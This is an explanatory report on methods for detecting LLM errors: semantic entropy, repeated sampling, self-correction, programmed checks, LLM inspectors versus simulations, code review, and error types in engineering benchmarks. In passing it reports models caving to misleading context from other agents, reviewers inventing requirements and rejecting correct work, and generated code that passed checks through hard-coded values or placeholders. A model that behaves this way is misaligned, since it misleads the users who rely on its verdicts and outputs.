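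VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed 5 of them. In one, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. Under one rule, the model should carry out such requests without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

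The whole search cost $55.62, or $11.12 for each confirmed conflict, not counting the reviewers' time. Xie and colleagues compared this with simpler methods that used the same model:

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | – |
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | – |
| Same groups of rules, no argument required | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
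| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

The costs in the last two rows are fairly close, but a reviewer has to read 221 reports in one case and 13 in the other. Even with VeriSpec, most reports were false alarms. Nobody has a complete list of the document's conflicts, so the number VeriSpec missed is unknown.

People wrote this rulebook, so the experiment doesn't show how often LLM output contradicts itself. But a long LLM-written report presents the same difficulty, since two contradictory statements may be many pages apart.

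### Asking again

Many wrong answers are too short to contain a contradiction, but a reader can ask the question again and compare the answers. Asking repeatedly for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, for example, produced three different dates.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their method has three steps:

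1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. They used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A language model does the sorting.
3. Work out the share p of the answers that falls in each group, and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups.

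The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as their meanings spread out. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* gives the example of five answers about whether a bank's profit rose. If four are yes and one is no, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Five answers with five different meanings would give ln 5, or 1.61. The second step matters because a model may express one fact in many ways, and a measure based only on wording would count those differences as uncertainty.

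Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping by meaning and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now very old.

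A longer text must first be split into factual claims. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers had software extract each claim, write questions that the claim would answer, and ask GPT-4 each question three more times. The grouping step can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm.

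Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They call these errors "confabulations" and say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word in almost the opposite sense, for a question that a model gets wrong in every rewording.

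### Why agreement might indicate truth

All such methods assume that right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, wrote this assumption down in three versions and tested each:

- A right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
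- Right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- A right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only the last version is useful in practice, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which answers are right. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question and, in most experiments, measured similarity by the words two answers share. On average, all three versions held on all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summaries and database queries.

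Part of this result comes from how answers were scored. For questions and summaries, an answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and answers that overlap with the same reference tend to overlap with each other. The database queries are better evidence because a query counted as right only if it returned the correct data. The pattern is also an average over a dataset, so it may not hold for a given question.

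The hypothesis held less well on two of the three query datasets for a model with extra training on the task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this training may make wrong answers less varied. If so, agreement between answers could become less informative as developers specialise a model for a particular field.

### Changing the context

Repeating the same prompt may be too weak a test. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, they put a remark about tourists visiting an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measured how much the spread of answers shifted. A large shift suggests that the model has no firm basis for its answer.

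They tested 16 models and compared the result with two simpler signals, the model's stated confidence and agreement under plain repetition. These are average AUROC scores on four of their six tests:

| Test | Stated confidence | Plain repetition | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
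| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Stated confidence was nearly useless. Adding sentences worked slightly better than plain repetition throughout the table, but it takes 60 answers per question. Both methods did poorly on statistics. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models kept getting wrong whatever the context, probably because the models had learned the same misconceptions.

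A model can also give the same correct answer every time and still change it when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after several other AI agents named Palis.

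They then asked whether a model holds on to a fact better if it also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets the related questions right:

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Among facts that the models had always answered correctly, those with high scores lost less accuracy under pressure from other agents. For three of the four models, accuracy fell by 16 to 19 points on the top-scoring 35% of facts and by 26 to 29 points on the bottom 35%. But calculating the score requires the true answers to all the questions, so this report counts it as an outside check, despite the word "consistency" in its name.

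### An engineer's 640 questions

In 2026, a self-described engineering leader tried repetition on the commercial models Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. The post, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, is aimed at uses such as aerospace engineering.

The questions were about sports, not engineering. The main one asked for the total playing time, in hours, of a league's season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. No website lists this figure, so the model had to find the number of games and calculate the total. Each model answered the question five times per league in each of two runs, for eight leagues ranging from America's National Football League to a Finnish women's basketball league. This produced 320 answers in 64 groups of five. The author calculated the true answers by hand. Web search was on, but each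 question went into a fresh conversation with the memory feature off, because answers had become artificially similar in early trials with memory on.

Accuracy was defined as 1 minus the relative error, and stability as 1 minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. Each prompt also included a question about how confident the model was, from 0 to 100%.

In a linear fit to the 64 points, the model's stated confidence accounted for only 2% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.02). The model stated 90% confidence in one answer that was almost 30% wrong. Stability predicted accuracy much better, with an R² of 0.94.

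The five points farthest from the line all came from the two least-covered leagues, and in four of them the answers were more stable than they were accurate. In some of these cases, the model neither knew nor looked up the number of games, and made much the same high guess each time. The author calls this failure "dangerous and misleading".

To catch such cases, the author used the other 320 questions, which asked each model, with web search off, for the winning score in a league's final game for each of five years. The author took a refusal to mean that the model had learned little about that league, and removed those points. For the remaining 52, R² rose to 0.995. Oddly, it mattered only whether the model gave a score, not whether the score was right. This filter depends on models declining to answer when they don't know, and Gemini 3 Flash guessed for every league in every year that its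 training covered.

The straight line is partly a result of arithmetic, because accuracy and stability are calculated from the same five numbers. Suppose the true figure is 100 hours and four of the five answers are right. If the fifth is 85, the average accuracy is 97% and the stability is 93%. If the fifth is 70, the figures are 94% and 86%. Doubling the error roughly doubles both shortfalls, so groups with one bad answer out of five fall close to a line whatever the subject. The useful finding is that these models were mostly right and that their mistakes usually differed from one attempt to the next. In both examples, a user who took the most common answer would have got the right figure.

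The author fitted the line to half of the data and tested it on the other half, where the largest error was 3.6%. The test shows that the pattern holds in new runs and for one more model, Grok, but not that it holds for other subjects, because both halves used the same eight leagues and the same questions. The author describes the work as exploratory and suitable for generating hypotheses.

The results could easily differ for engineering questions. In the beam example, a model that has learned L/200 as the usual deflection limit will allow 30 mm every time. Its answers would be perfectly stable but all wrong under a code that requires L/250.

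### Stable but wrong

If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting that answer n times in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.5, the chance of getting it five times in a row is 3%, so repeating the question will almost certainly expose the problem. For p = 0.99, five attempts will all give the same wrong answer 95% of the time, and 20 attempts will do so 82% of the time.

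Stable errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, are more common on some kinds of questions than others. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3 8B, gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on a general-knowledge test. The share of stable errors is probably higher, since differently worded answers can mean the same thing. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from the people who hold them.

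*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) examines a related signal, the model's confidence as it generates an answer, and finds that it is also unreliable for citations, because it tends to be higher for incorrect citations than for correct ones. Someone has to look up a citation to verify it. Confidence also doesn't distinguish a stated fact from an honest "I don't know", because models generate both with high confidence.

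Liu and colleagues, who proposed writing down experts' unwritten knowledge, object to the whole approach because they think comparing samples measures a model's internal state rather than whether its answers are true.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't verify an answer, but it can help decide which answers to check first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 200 wrong, and we accept only the answers that come out the same ten times. If 12% of the 200 wrong answers and 600 of the 800 right ones are that stable, we accept 24 wrong answers and 600 right ones. About 4% of the accepted answers (24/624) are then wrong, down from 20% if we accepted everything, and a person has 376 answers left to check instead of 1,000.

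If half of the wrong answers are stable, however, 100 are accepted and the false-accept rate is 14%. The value of agreement therefore depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes in a given field. Measuring this requires checking a sample of the stable answers against an outside source, and results for sports leagues or trivia may not apply to other fields.

### Correcting answers without help

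A model can also reread its own answer and try to improve it. Liu and colleagues, citing studies from 2024, say that models cannot reliably correct their reasoning this way and often make it worse. Newer results are more favourable, but only for some tasks.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), models answered a question, reviewed their answer and revised it, with no tools or hints. One task was to set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on this task, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

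On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the gains were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 34.2% to 35.4%, and neither change was statistically significant. Even random switching would correct some answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrections were almost cancelled out by new errors. It changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

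A third test contained many kinds of puzzle, and the models gained more from revision on the puzzles that two LLM judges had rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This fits the idea that self-correction works when the question contains what the model needs to check its answer. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with taking several fresh answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

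It isn't clear whether stronger models are better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors, because stronger models' errors are deeper. In Stav and colleagues' results, the strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors on open-ended puzzles, about 9%, but corrected all of its errors on the logical formulas.

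Rereading also can't supply a fact the model never learned. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, notes that a model's own critique cannot identify the missing information in such cases. A model that never learned the L/250 rule will still pass the beam, however many times it recalculates the sag.

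## Experiments that compare reading an answer with testing it

When a model rereads its own answer, it may repeat its original mistake. A short program that checks the answer doesn't share the model's tendencies, and if the program runs code or a simulation, it can produce information found in neither the request nor the answer. Two engineering experiments from 2026 measured how much such programs help, one with computer networks and the other with soft materials such as rubber and skin.

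### Programmed checks for computer networks

Companies that run computer networks are often unwilling to send their configurations and logs to an outside AI provider. They can run small models on their own machines, but these make more mistakes. Masood and Nofal built Touchstone to address this problem. It gives each request to seven small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, checks their answers with short programs, and sends whatever remains doubtful to GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI.

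In one task, the models must say whether a list of network requirements contradicts itself. One list says that "geneva cannot reach 100.0.4.0/24", a block of network addresses, and then that the same block "is accessible from geneva". The checking program extracts every pair of place and address block and looks for one that is listed as both reachable and unreachable. If it finds one, its result overrides any model's answer that there is no conflict. The program is only 43 lines long, probably because the requirements are so regular. Ordinary prose would be much harder to check this way.

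Another task is to translate written requests into structured rules. Suppose a request says that traffic from Barcelona can reach 100.0.9.0/24. If the model's rule mentions Madrid or a different address block, the program finds that the rule isn't grounded in the request, because that name or number doesn't appear there. The program also uses the clause count described earlier to catch requirements that the model dropped.

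For log lines, the check is again whether a template can regenerate the original line. For example, if a line begins "Failed password" and then names the user and the address, a template that begins "Accepted password" fails because no values for its wildcards can reproduce the line.

The models also write Python functions that find routes through a network, and Touchstone runs these functions on test cases. For example, if two computers are on the same local network, the function must return the direct path between them.

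Masood and Nofal use "intrinsic" in a wider sense that covers all these checks, but only the test cases for routing functions are an outside check. The checks on contradictions, grounding and log lines use only the request and the answer, so they are consistency checks.

After the checks, Touchstone usually takes a vote. Each model's vote has a weight w that depends on how well the model did in a trial:

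w = max(0.02, a − c)^1.5

Here a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% on the contradiction task. A model with 84% accuracy would have a weight of 0.198 and one with 60% accuracy a weight of 0.032, so the better model would count about six times as much. Touchstone bases an answer's score on the share of the total weight that supports it, and lowers the score if a rule is ungrounded. It keeps the answer if the score is at least 60% and otherwise asks GPT-5.5. A proven contradiction or a routing function that passes its tests settles the matter without a vote.

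| Task | Inputs | Best small model | Touchstone | GPT-5.5 | Sent to GPT-5.5 | False-accept rate of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 500 | 84.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Translating requests | 500 | 74.0% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 17% | 5.6% |
| Log lines, OpenSSH | 300 | 74.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 37% | 27.7% |
| Log lines, HDFS | 300 | 86.3% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7% | 14.4% |
| Log lines, Proxifier | 300 | 65.0% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 42% | 30.0% |
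| Routing code | 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 75% | – |
| Telecom knowledge | 500 | 78.0% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 16% | no check |

(OpenSSH, HDFS and Proxifier are the programs that produced the logs.)

### How much the checks contributed

Touchstone came close to GPT-5.5's accuracy on contradictions while sending it only 16% of the inputs. It got 7 of the 500 wrong, even though its check had a false-accept rate of zero. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on this task, so the seven errors were presumably on inputs that Touchstone didn't send to it. The false-accept rate of zero seems to mean that Touchstone never accepted a model's "no conflict" answer once the program had found a contradiction. When the program found none, Touchstone had to rely on the vote.

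The check on log lines seems to have done very little. Without the check, the best small model got 26%, 14% and 35% of the templates wrong on the three logs. Among templates that passed it, 28%, 14% and 30% were wrong. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same templates, but most wrong templates appear to pass.

Touchstone nevertheless scored 99.7% on the OpenSSH log. Masood and Nofal attribute this largely to GPT-5.5, which handled 37% of the lines. But Touchstone answered the other 189 lines itself, with at most one error. A 28% error rate would have produced about 52 errors, so the vote among the seven models must have removed nearly all of them.

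The vote didn't help with telecom knowledge, where no check exists. Touchstone sent 16% of the questions to GPT-5.5 and still scored only 78.2%, against 78.0% for the best small model and 84.2% for GPT-5.5. The small models probably agreed on many wrong answers. Masood and Nofal conclude that small local models suit a task if someone can write a good check for it. The telecom result fits this conclusion, but the OpenSSH result shows that voting can work well with a poor check. These results compare different tasks, not the same task with and without its check, so they can't separate the effects of the check, the vote and GPT-5.5.

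A good check also helps little if none of the answers is right. Together, the small models solved only two of the eight routing problems, and eight problems are too few to conclude much more.

### Material models and nine constraints

A constitutive model is a formula or program that predicts how a material resists deformation. Engineers fit the model to measurements of a few simple cases, such as pulling on a strip of rubber, and then use it to calculate what happens in a more complicated case, such as a tyre on a road. Writing a good model for a new material can take an expert years.

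In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) used two LLMs to design material models. One, the creator, writes code for a small neural network that calculates the elastic energy stored in the material, from which the stress follows. The other, the inspector, reads the code and judges whether it meets each of nine physical constraints. If the inspector reports a violation, it gives its reasons and the creator revises the code. The researchers used data on brain tissue, pig skin, a real rubber and a fictitious one.

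One constraint, thermodynamic consistency, is that an elastic material can't produce energy from nothing. If someone stretches a piece of rubber, shears it and returns it to its original shape, the total work must be zero. Otherwise, repeating the cycle would create energy.

Another constraint, material symmetry, requires the model to predict the same response in directions where the material behaves the same. Rubber behaves the same in every direction, so a strip cut along a sheet must respond like one cut across it. Pig skin has fibres that run mostly one way, so only rotations about the fibres and a few reflections must leave its energy unchanged.

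To find out whether the models really met the constraints, Tacke and colleagues ran them on many deformations. For thermodynamic consistency, they took each model round closed loops of deformation in small steps and added up the work δW done in each step. A model passed this part of the test if

|Σ δW| / Σ |δW| ≤ 0.01

so that the net work was at most 1% of all the work done along the way. For the symmetry of rubber and brain tissue, they took about 35 deformations, applied 18 rotations and reflections to each, and required the energy to stay the same to about three significant digits.

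If a rubber model gives an energy of 5 for a strip cut one way and 6 for the same strip cut the other way, it violates the constraint, whatever further tests show. But a model that passes all of the roughly 630 comparisons could still fail another one, so the true share of compliant models could be somewhat lower than the share Tacke and colleagues report. They argue that a pass is still strong evidence, because the energy functions are smooth and a coding mistake usually shows up over a whole range of deformations.

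This case falls between the two kinds of signal. A violation is a contradiction between the code and the list of constraints. The inspector has both, and a mathematician could in principle prove the contradiction by reading them, so the signal is intrinsic. But the researchers found the violations by running the code, which is an outside check.

Verifying the nine constraints requires no measurements of the material, and a model can meet all of them and still describe the material badly. Among the two Opus LLMs' brain-tissue models that met all nine, the most accurate explained 98% of the variation in the shear measurements but only 45% in the tension measurements, and only a comparison with laboratory data could reveal the poor fit in tension.

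### What the inspector added

These are the shares of accepted models that passed all the numerical tests:

| LLM | Creator alone | With an inspector that reads | With an inspector that can also run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Each percentage covers about 120 models, from ten runs on each of four datasets with three accepted models per run. The inspector's contribution for Opus is therefore about six models, and the drop from 95% to 93% is two or three. Either could be due to chance. Kimi's rise from 60% to 83% is about 28 models, which is too many to be due to chance.

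The inspector could run the tests that the researchers used for scoring, so running all of them on every model and rejecting every failure would have scored 100%. But Tacke and colleagues wanted to see what the LLMs understood for themselves, so they told the inspector to use the tests only when it was unsure. Opus usually ran one or two and sometimes passed a violation because it hadn't tested the relevant constraint. Kimi tended to run either all of them or none.

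### False alarms from reading

The researchers tested a random sample of the models that the Opus inspector had rejected by reading alone, and 97% passed all the tests. The sample probably contained a few dozen models, and only one had a real violation. The Kimi inspector's rejections were correct more often, with real violations in 63% of the models it rejected, but it also accepted far more bad models.

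Most of Opus's false alarms concerned ellipticity, a condition on the energy function that keeps a material stable under load. Ellipticity is hard to judge from code because it depends on how the energy curves in every direction at every possible deformation. Tacke and colleagues consider this caution desirable because an unnecessary revision does less harm than a bad model. They also report that the Opus inspector had no objections to the next version in 90% of cases. But if there was usually nothing to fix, the 90% figure mostly shows that the creator satisfied the inspector.

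False alarms can also lead to new errors. In a side experiment on the fictitious rubber, the researchers used shorter prompts that named the nine constraints without explaining them. Without an inspector, the Opus creator produced compliant models 83% of the time. With an inspector that only read the code, none of the 30 accepted models complied. The inspector had reported violations of constraints that the models already met, and in almost every round the creator responded by adding a term that depends on the change in volume. This term broke material symmetry in all 30 models. When the inspector could run the tests, 90% of the accepted models complied.

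The 0% figure may overstate the failure. These models assume that rubber keeps its volume, so a term that depends only on volume should have no effect on any shape that real rubber can take. The symmetry test also includes mirror images, where the volume ratio changes from 1 to −1, and the models probably failed there. They violated the constraint as written, but perhaps only in states that rubber never reaches.

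With the same short prompts, adding Kimi's inspector raised the share of compliant models from 0% for the creator alone to 30%, and letting the inspector run the tests raised it to 77%.

The two experiments show that a check can make a particular system more reliable, and that an LLM's objections can be mostly wrong even when its approvals are mostly right. They don't show how often either happens in other fields or with newer models. They also don't compare reading directly with testing, because Touchstone has no LLM that reads the answers, and Tacke and colleagues' inspector reads the code even when it can also run tests.

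### The same design process with a different judge

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. An LLM proposes changes to a building's structure, such as adding a wall or a core. A simulation then calculates how the building responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes, and the process stops once the design meets every limit or the budget runs out.

The researchers then replaced the simulation with an LLM judge and kept everything else the same. The judge saw the brief, the limits from the design code and the dimensions of the structure, but no simulation results. Each version made 180 attempts, three for each of 60 buildings. Converted from percentages into numbers of designs, the results were:

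| Judge | Accepted | Met the limits | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 140 | 140 | 0% |
| The same LLM that proposed the changes | 89 | 37 | 58% |
| A stronger LLM | 72 | 31 | 57% |

The simulation's perfect score is guaranteed, because the same simulation decided which designs met the limits, but the LLM judges' scores are informative. The judges were given all the limits and still accepted more bad designs than good ones, probably because nobody can tell how far a tower will sway from a list of column sizes without a long calculation. The stronger LLM was hardly any better. The process also produced far fewer good designs with an LLM judge than with the simulation, partly because the judge's mistakes misdirected the repairs.

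A design can pass the simulation and still be unsafe. In the main experiment, the same LLM proposed changes to 130 buildings, and 91% of the designs met the limits used during the design process. Only 61% also passed a later simulation based on a recorded earthquake, and 36% passed every check, including a wind simulation and a rule about beam proportions. All of these checks share one physical model, so an error in that model would affect all of them.

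### Reviewing code without running it

LLMs that review computer code tend to make the opposite mistake. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models code for parts of computer chips, one module at a time, together with a specification. The modules came in 114 pairs, and simulation had established which module in each pair was correct and which was faulty.

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. In some of these rejections the model misapplied a rule of the programming language, and in others it added a requirement that wasn't in the specification. The results probably differ from those for the building designs because a module's code determines everything the module does, so a reader can follow a signal through it line by line.

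Repeating the question didn't help. Mahmud asked three of the models for five verdicts on each module, and 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict all five times. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped weaker models a great deal, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. When the verdict came first, it was sometimes premature. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained why it was faulty.

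A model can also reject a faulty module for the wrong reason. Across all the models, 94% of the correct rejections identified the real fault. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules and explained the fault correctly in only 41%. An engineer who followed its incorrect explanations would look for the fault in the wrong place.

The simulation results were sometimes wrong too. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six in which the supposedly faulty module behaved the same as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs had accounted for half of all the "missed" faults, even though the models that accepted these modules were right.

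Errors in the tests can also make reviewers look too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that LLMs often rejected correct programs, especially when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) replicated the study with six newer models. With that prompt, the newer models rejected 20% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 61% in the original results.

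Farrag then checked the labels and found that the tests in one of the collections had been defined but never run. After correcting the labels, Farrag still found inputs that exposed faults in 79 programs that had passed. When those programs were counted as faulty, the models rejected only 3.7% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the code. They accepted about 1% of the faulty ones. Many of the apparent false alarms had been real faults that the tests missed.

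The same could be true of some of the models the Opus inspector rejected, since the 97% figure means only that the numerical tests found no violation. But Tacke and colleagues tested many more cases than a typical software test suite does, so most of the inspector's objections were probably unfounded.

### Tests that look in the wrong place

A test can also miss an error if it never varies the input that would expose it. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, studied simulation programs that LLMs write to answer what-if questions about processes such as loan applications. The usual test is whether a program reproduces past records. In one set of records, every applicant had taken exactly one day to fill in a form. One program matched these records perfectly because it used a hard-coded time of one day instead of the recorded times. It still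 used one day when the what-if question changed an applicant's time to one second.

Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, and the test against past records removed only 70 of them. The researchers' own system, Vouch, also changes the kind of input that the question is about and checks whether the right outputs change. For the loan program, it could make another applicant take an hour longer and check whether any output changes. Vouch left only 5 wrong answers but also withheld 7% of the correct ones.

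In an experiment by Abdul-Muumin and colleagues, reading an answer worked nearly as well as testing it. On a sample of 2,028 answers, they compared Vouch, which tests answers, with an LLM judge that read the program, the records and the answer. When both kept the same number of answers, 0.2% of those Vouch kept were wrong, compared with 1.1% for a judge based on Claude Haiku 5.5. In a comparison on only 101 answers, neither Vouch nor a judge based on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept any wrong ones.

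The researchers also tried a judge that could run the program itself. With Haiku, the judge ran it for only 42% of the answers and decided the rest by reading. The inspector in the materials experiment also often didn't use the tests it had.

Reading can catch problems that other checks miss. In *More with Less* (2026), a study of LLMs that translate scientific code, a separate LLM reviewed 999 results and rejected 117 that had passed the checks during translation. In 31 of these, it found placeholder code where the real calculation should have been. These are the reviewer's verdicts, so some may be false alarms, but placeholder code is easy to recognise.

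Vouch did worse than a simpler method based on reading when the rules of a process changed. The researchers added one worker to a team and asked questions about the new arrangement. Every program failed to reproduce the new records, so Vouch withheld every answer. The simpler method had an LLM read the new rules and answer the question itself, then kept the program's answer only if the two agreed. This method kept answers to 47% of the questions, and all of those answers were correct.

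## Errors found in engineering benchmarks

A check's usefulness depends on which mistakes models make. Several engineering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, also sort wrong answers by type.

For obscure knowledge, but not for textbook problems, the benchmarks support the expectation that as models improve, most of their remaining errors will be extrinsic, such as a formula they never learned. This would follow if newer models make fewer arithmetic slips and contradict themselves less. Careful reading would then catch a shrinking share of errors.

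Most of the categories describe the cause of an error, such as a lack of domain knowledge, rather than the evidence a reader has. Sorting them into intrinsic and extrinsic signals therefore takes some judgement, and several categories contain both kinds.

### Design tasks

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics and analogue chips. One task might be to design a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank. Many designs would be acceptable, so a program extracts the design from the model's answer and tests it, usually by simulation. The design passes if it meets every requirement.

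The researchers tested twelve models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3, with three attempts per task. o3 did best, with an average pass rate of 34%. No model passed any of the analogue chip tasks.

For three of the models, the researchers read the failed designs and labelled the errors by hand. One design could get several labels. The figures for each model add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the labels, not of the failed designs.

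| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% | Extrinsic | The prompt doesn't contain the missing rule or fact |
| Violates a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% | Mixed | The limit is in the prompt, but seeing the violation may take a simulation |
| Reuses a memorised solution that doesn't fit | 15.9% | 10.5% | Mixed | The solution may contradict the prompt, or may only fail in a test |
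| Invents equations or parameters | 12.4% | 13.2% | Mostly extrinsic | Somebody usually has to look them up |
| Miscalculates | 6.2% | 7.0% | Intrinsic | A reader can redo the calculation |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% | – | – |

The third model, o4-mini, had the largest share of calculation errors, at 9%. Across the three models, missing domain knowledge and violated constraints together made up roughly 55% to 67% of the labels.

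Errors other than calculation errors can also be intrinsic, so the low share of calculation errors doesn't mean that over 90% of the errors were extrinsic. Suppose a request requires a tank to settle within 60 seconds of a disturbance, and the tank's time constant without a controller is 100 seconds. The answer proposes a simple controller that makes the tank respond five times as fast, which cuts the time constant to 20 seconds. Settling takes about four time constants, or 80 seconds, so the design breaks the limit. An engineer can work this out on paper, but for a flexible robot arm, the same kind of violation might show up only in a simulation.

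One of EngDesign's labels covers both errors that are visible on paper and errors that are not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's extrinsic share could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if all the errors with that label were visible on paper, to 92%, if none were.

Test results helped the models repair their designs. On 71 of the tasks, the model was given its previous design, with the scores and simulation logs, and asked to improve it. o3's pass rate rose from about a third to almost 60% after ten rounds, though the analogue chip designs still failed. Some of that gain may simply come from having more attempts.

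### Textbook problems

Calculation errors are much more common in a benchmark that Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) first released as *EngChain*. A program generates its problems by filling templates with random but realistic values. The October 2026 version, called EngTrace, has 150 templates from five branches of engineering, including chemical and civil, and uses 15 problems from each template.

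Engineers with expertise in the relevant branch read 137 wrong answers from four models. Three experts read each answer, which gives 411 readings.

| Category | Readings | Signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 261 | Intrinsic | The reader has the numbers and can redo the step |
| Formula or principle | 73 | Extrinsic | The problem usually leaves the formula for the model to supply |
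| Setup or assumption | 37 | Mixed | It may contradict the problem, or only normal engineering practice |
| Sign or direction | 11 | Mixed | The problem may state the direction or leave it to convention |
| Hallucination | 7 | Mostly extrinsic | Somebody usually has to look up the invented content |
| Unit | 1 | Intrinsic | The units on the two sides of an equation have to match |
| No error | 21 | – | The expert considered the answer correct |

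In 67% of the readings where experts found an error, they attributed it to a calculation. The experts agreed closely, so this result doesn't reflect the opinion of one strict reader.

Experts chose the unit error category in only one of 411 readings, and the other two experts who read the same answer chose something else. Checking units may still be worthwhile, because a wrong formula often gives the wrong units too, and an expert would probably have put such a case under "formula or principle".

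The mix of errors also depended on difficulty. Calculation slips made up 92% of errors on easy problems but only 60% on advanced ones, where 29% were wrong formulas or principles.

In one experiment, Gull and colleagues added the governing equations to the problem so that the models didn't have to recall them. The weakest of the three models they tried, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 81% to 88%. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 didn't change significantly, presumably because they mostly knew the equations already.

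Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had a much larger effect, raising its accuracy from 86% to 96%. Without that extra reasoning, about three quarters of its errors were calculation slips. Offering it a Python interpreter made no difference, even though the interpreter could have done the arithmetic. The model may not have used it for the steps it got wrong.

Some of the errors were very small. A few templates require an exact number of digits, though the last digit would rarely matter to an engineer sizing a pipe. Relaxing that rule made 11 more of Claude Sonnet 5's answers count as correct, which raised its accuracy from 98.7% to 99.2% and removed over a third of its errors.

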